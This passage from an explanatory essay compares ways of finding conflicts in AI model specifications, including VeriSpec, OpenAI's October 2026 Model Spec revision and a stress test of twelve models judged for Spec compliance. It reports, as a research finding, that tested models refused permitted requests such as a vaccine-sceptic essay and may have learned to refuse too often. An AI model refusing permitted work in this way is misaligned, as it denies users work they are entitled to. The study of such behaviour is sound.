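The five attempts produced 17 reports of 13 different candidate conflicts. Most candidates came up only once, which suggests that more attempts would have found more. If every candidate had the same chance of being reported in each attempt, that chance would be about 13%, and five attempts would miss about half of all candidates. This estimate is rough, and the attempts may have missed a smaller share of the real conflicts, which may be easier to spot than false alarms.

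VeriSpec also checks only for conflicts between two rules, so it would miss a conflict among three requirements, like the service agent's. It does not compare rules that never share a group.

### The revision of October 2026

Xie and colleagues audited the 18 August 2026 version of the Model Spec, and OpenAI published a new version on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also updates the explanation of how to resolve conflicts between instructions, adds guidance on using context and drops most of the detailed style advice, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

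One change is relevant to the slavery example. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This might mean that the model should write the monologue, unless the rule about human rights violations still applies to fiction. The audit's five findings therefore describe the August text, and someone would have to recheck each one against the new text.

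In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. In August, the principle overrode any user-level rule it conflicted with. Now they have equal rank, so the hierarchy no longer settles such conflicts. A revision can therefore create an unresolved conflict without changing what any rule requires.

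Mowshowitz also observes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases. Contradictions are harder to find between broad values than between specific rules, because a response can almost always be honest to some degree and caring to some degree. A search like VeriSpec's might therefore find fewer conflicts in a document that relied more on broad values, but the model, or the people who label its training data, would still have to weigh conflicting values against each other.

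### Looking for conflicts in how models behave

Another method tests the document indirectly, through models that a company has already trained to follow it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. One request was for a paragraph, without any caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

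Removing failed attempts and near-duplicates left over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of the scenario's two values. Disagreement is measured by the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each value, using the larger of the two results. A scenario has high disagreement if that figure is at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to be 3 or more points apart. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

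Three language models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer was flagged if most of the judges either found that it broke the Spec or could not decide.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 61% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82% | 5.1% |

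Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 13-fold increase in violations, but this counts only scenarios where all five models were flagged. The 5-fold figure compares the last row with the first. The 13-fold figure compares the scenarios with the most disagreement among OpenAI's models, where the share was 9.7%, with those with the least, where it was 0.7%.

If five different answers all fail, there may be no answer that would pass. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which helping the user seemed to break a safety rule and refusing seemed to break the rule to assume good intentions. But five failures don't prove that a sixth answer would also fail. In one scenario, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a tension with the Spec's principles about accuracy. They also point out that the Spec tells models to present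 views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, so writing the essay might have complied, and the models may have learned to refuse too often.

The test shows more clearly when rules don't conflict, because one answer that complies with every applicable rule shows that they can all be satisfied in that scenario. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, at least one model passed about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from models failing to follow rules they could have followed, or from rules that allow very different answers. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun and only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed all the answers.

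These results depend on the judges, and any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers, while the other two each flagged about 36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to ambiguous wording in the Spec. If they are right, the disagreements are useful to whoever revises the Spec, but they also make the violation counts less reliable.

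The tested models' behaviour was also poor evidence about the document in some respects. In OpenAI's own later compliance test, GPT-4o scored 72%, o3 80% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. All three took the same test, so the improvement must have come from the models. Xie and colleagues add that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Spec it used to train a given model, and that if all models settle a conflict in the same way, their behaviour won't reveal the conflict.

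The larger drawback is that by the time a company has five models trained on its document, training has already settled the conflicts, so the results can only improve the document for the next training run. A company writing its first specification could use other companies' models, since shared failures were also more common when the twelve models disagreed, though the increase was smaller. VeriSpec also needs a capable language model, but that model doesn't have to be trained on the document, so a designer can use VeriSpec before any training starts.

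### What each method can prove

| Method | If it reports a conflict | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, vacuous conflicts | The translated rules conflict | The translated rules have no such conflict |
| Solver, situational conflicts | The translated rules conflict in the situation given | There may still be transitive conflicts |
| VeriSpec | Reviewers have a situation and an argument to check | Very little |
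| Stress test | Every answer tried was flagged | Some answer passed in each scenario tried, if the judges were right |

Because the methods work best on different parts of a specification, a designer could write the few rules that must never fail in SLEEC form, check them with a solver, and use a language model to search the rest for conflicts. But the solver wouldn't detect a conflict between a SLEEC rule and a sentence left in prose.

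None of these methods, used as described, finds a conflict that arises only from base rates. Suppose a court's rulebook requires both predictive parity and error-rate balance. A solver given only these rules will find a solution, such as one in which both groups have the same base rate. VeriSpec searches for a situation in which no response obeys both rules, but neither flagging nor releasing a single defendant breaks either rule. The stress test also evaluates one answer at a time. A designer who finds rules like these has to add the base rates, such as 51% and 39%, and a minimum true positive rate, then check the rules with FACT's equations.
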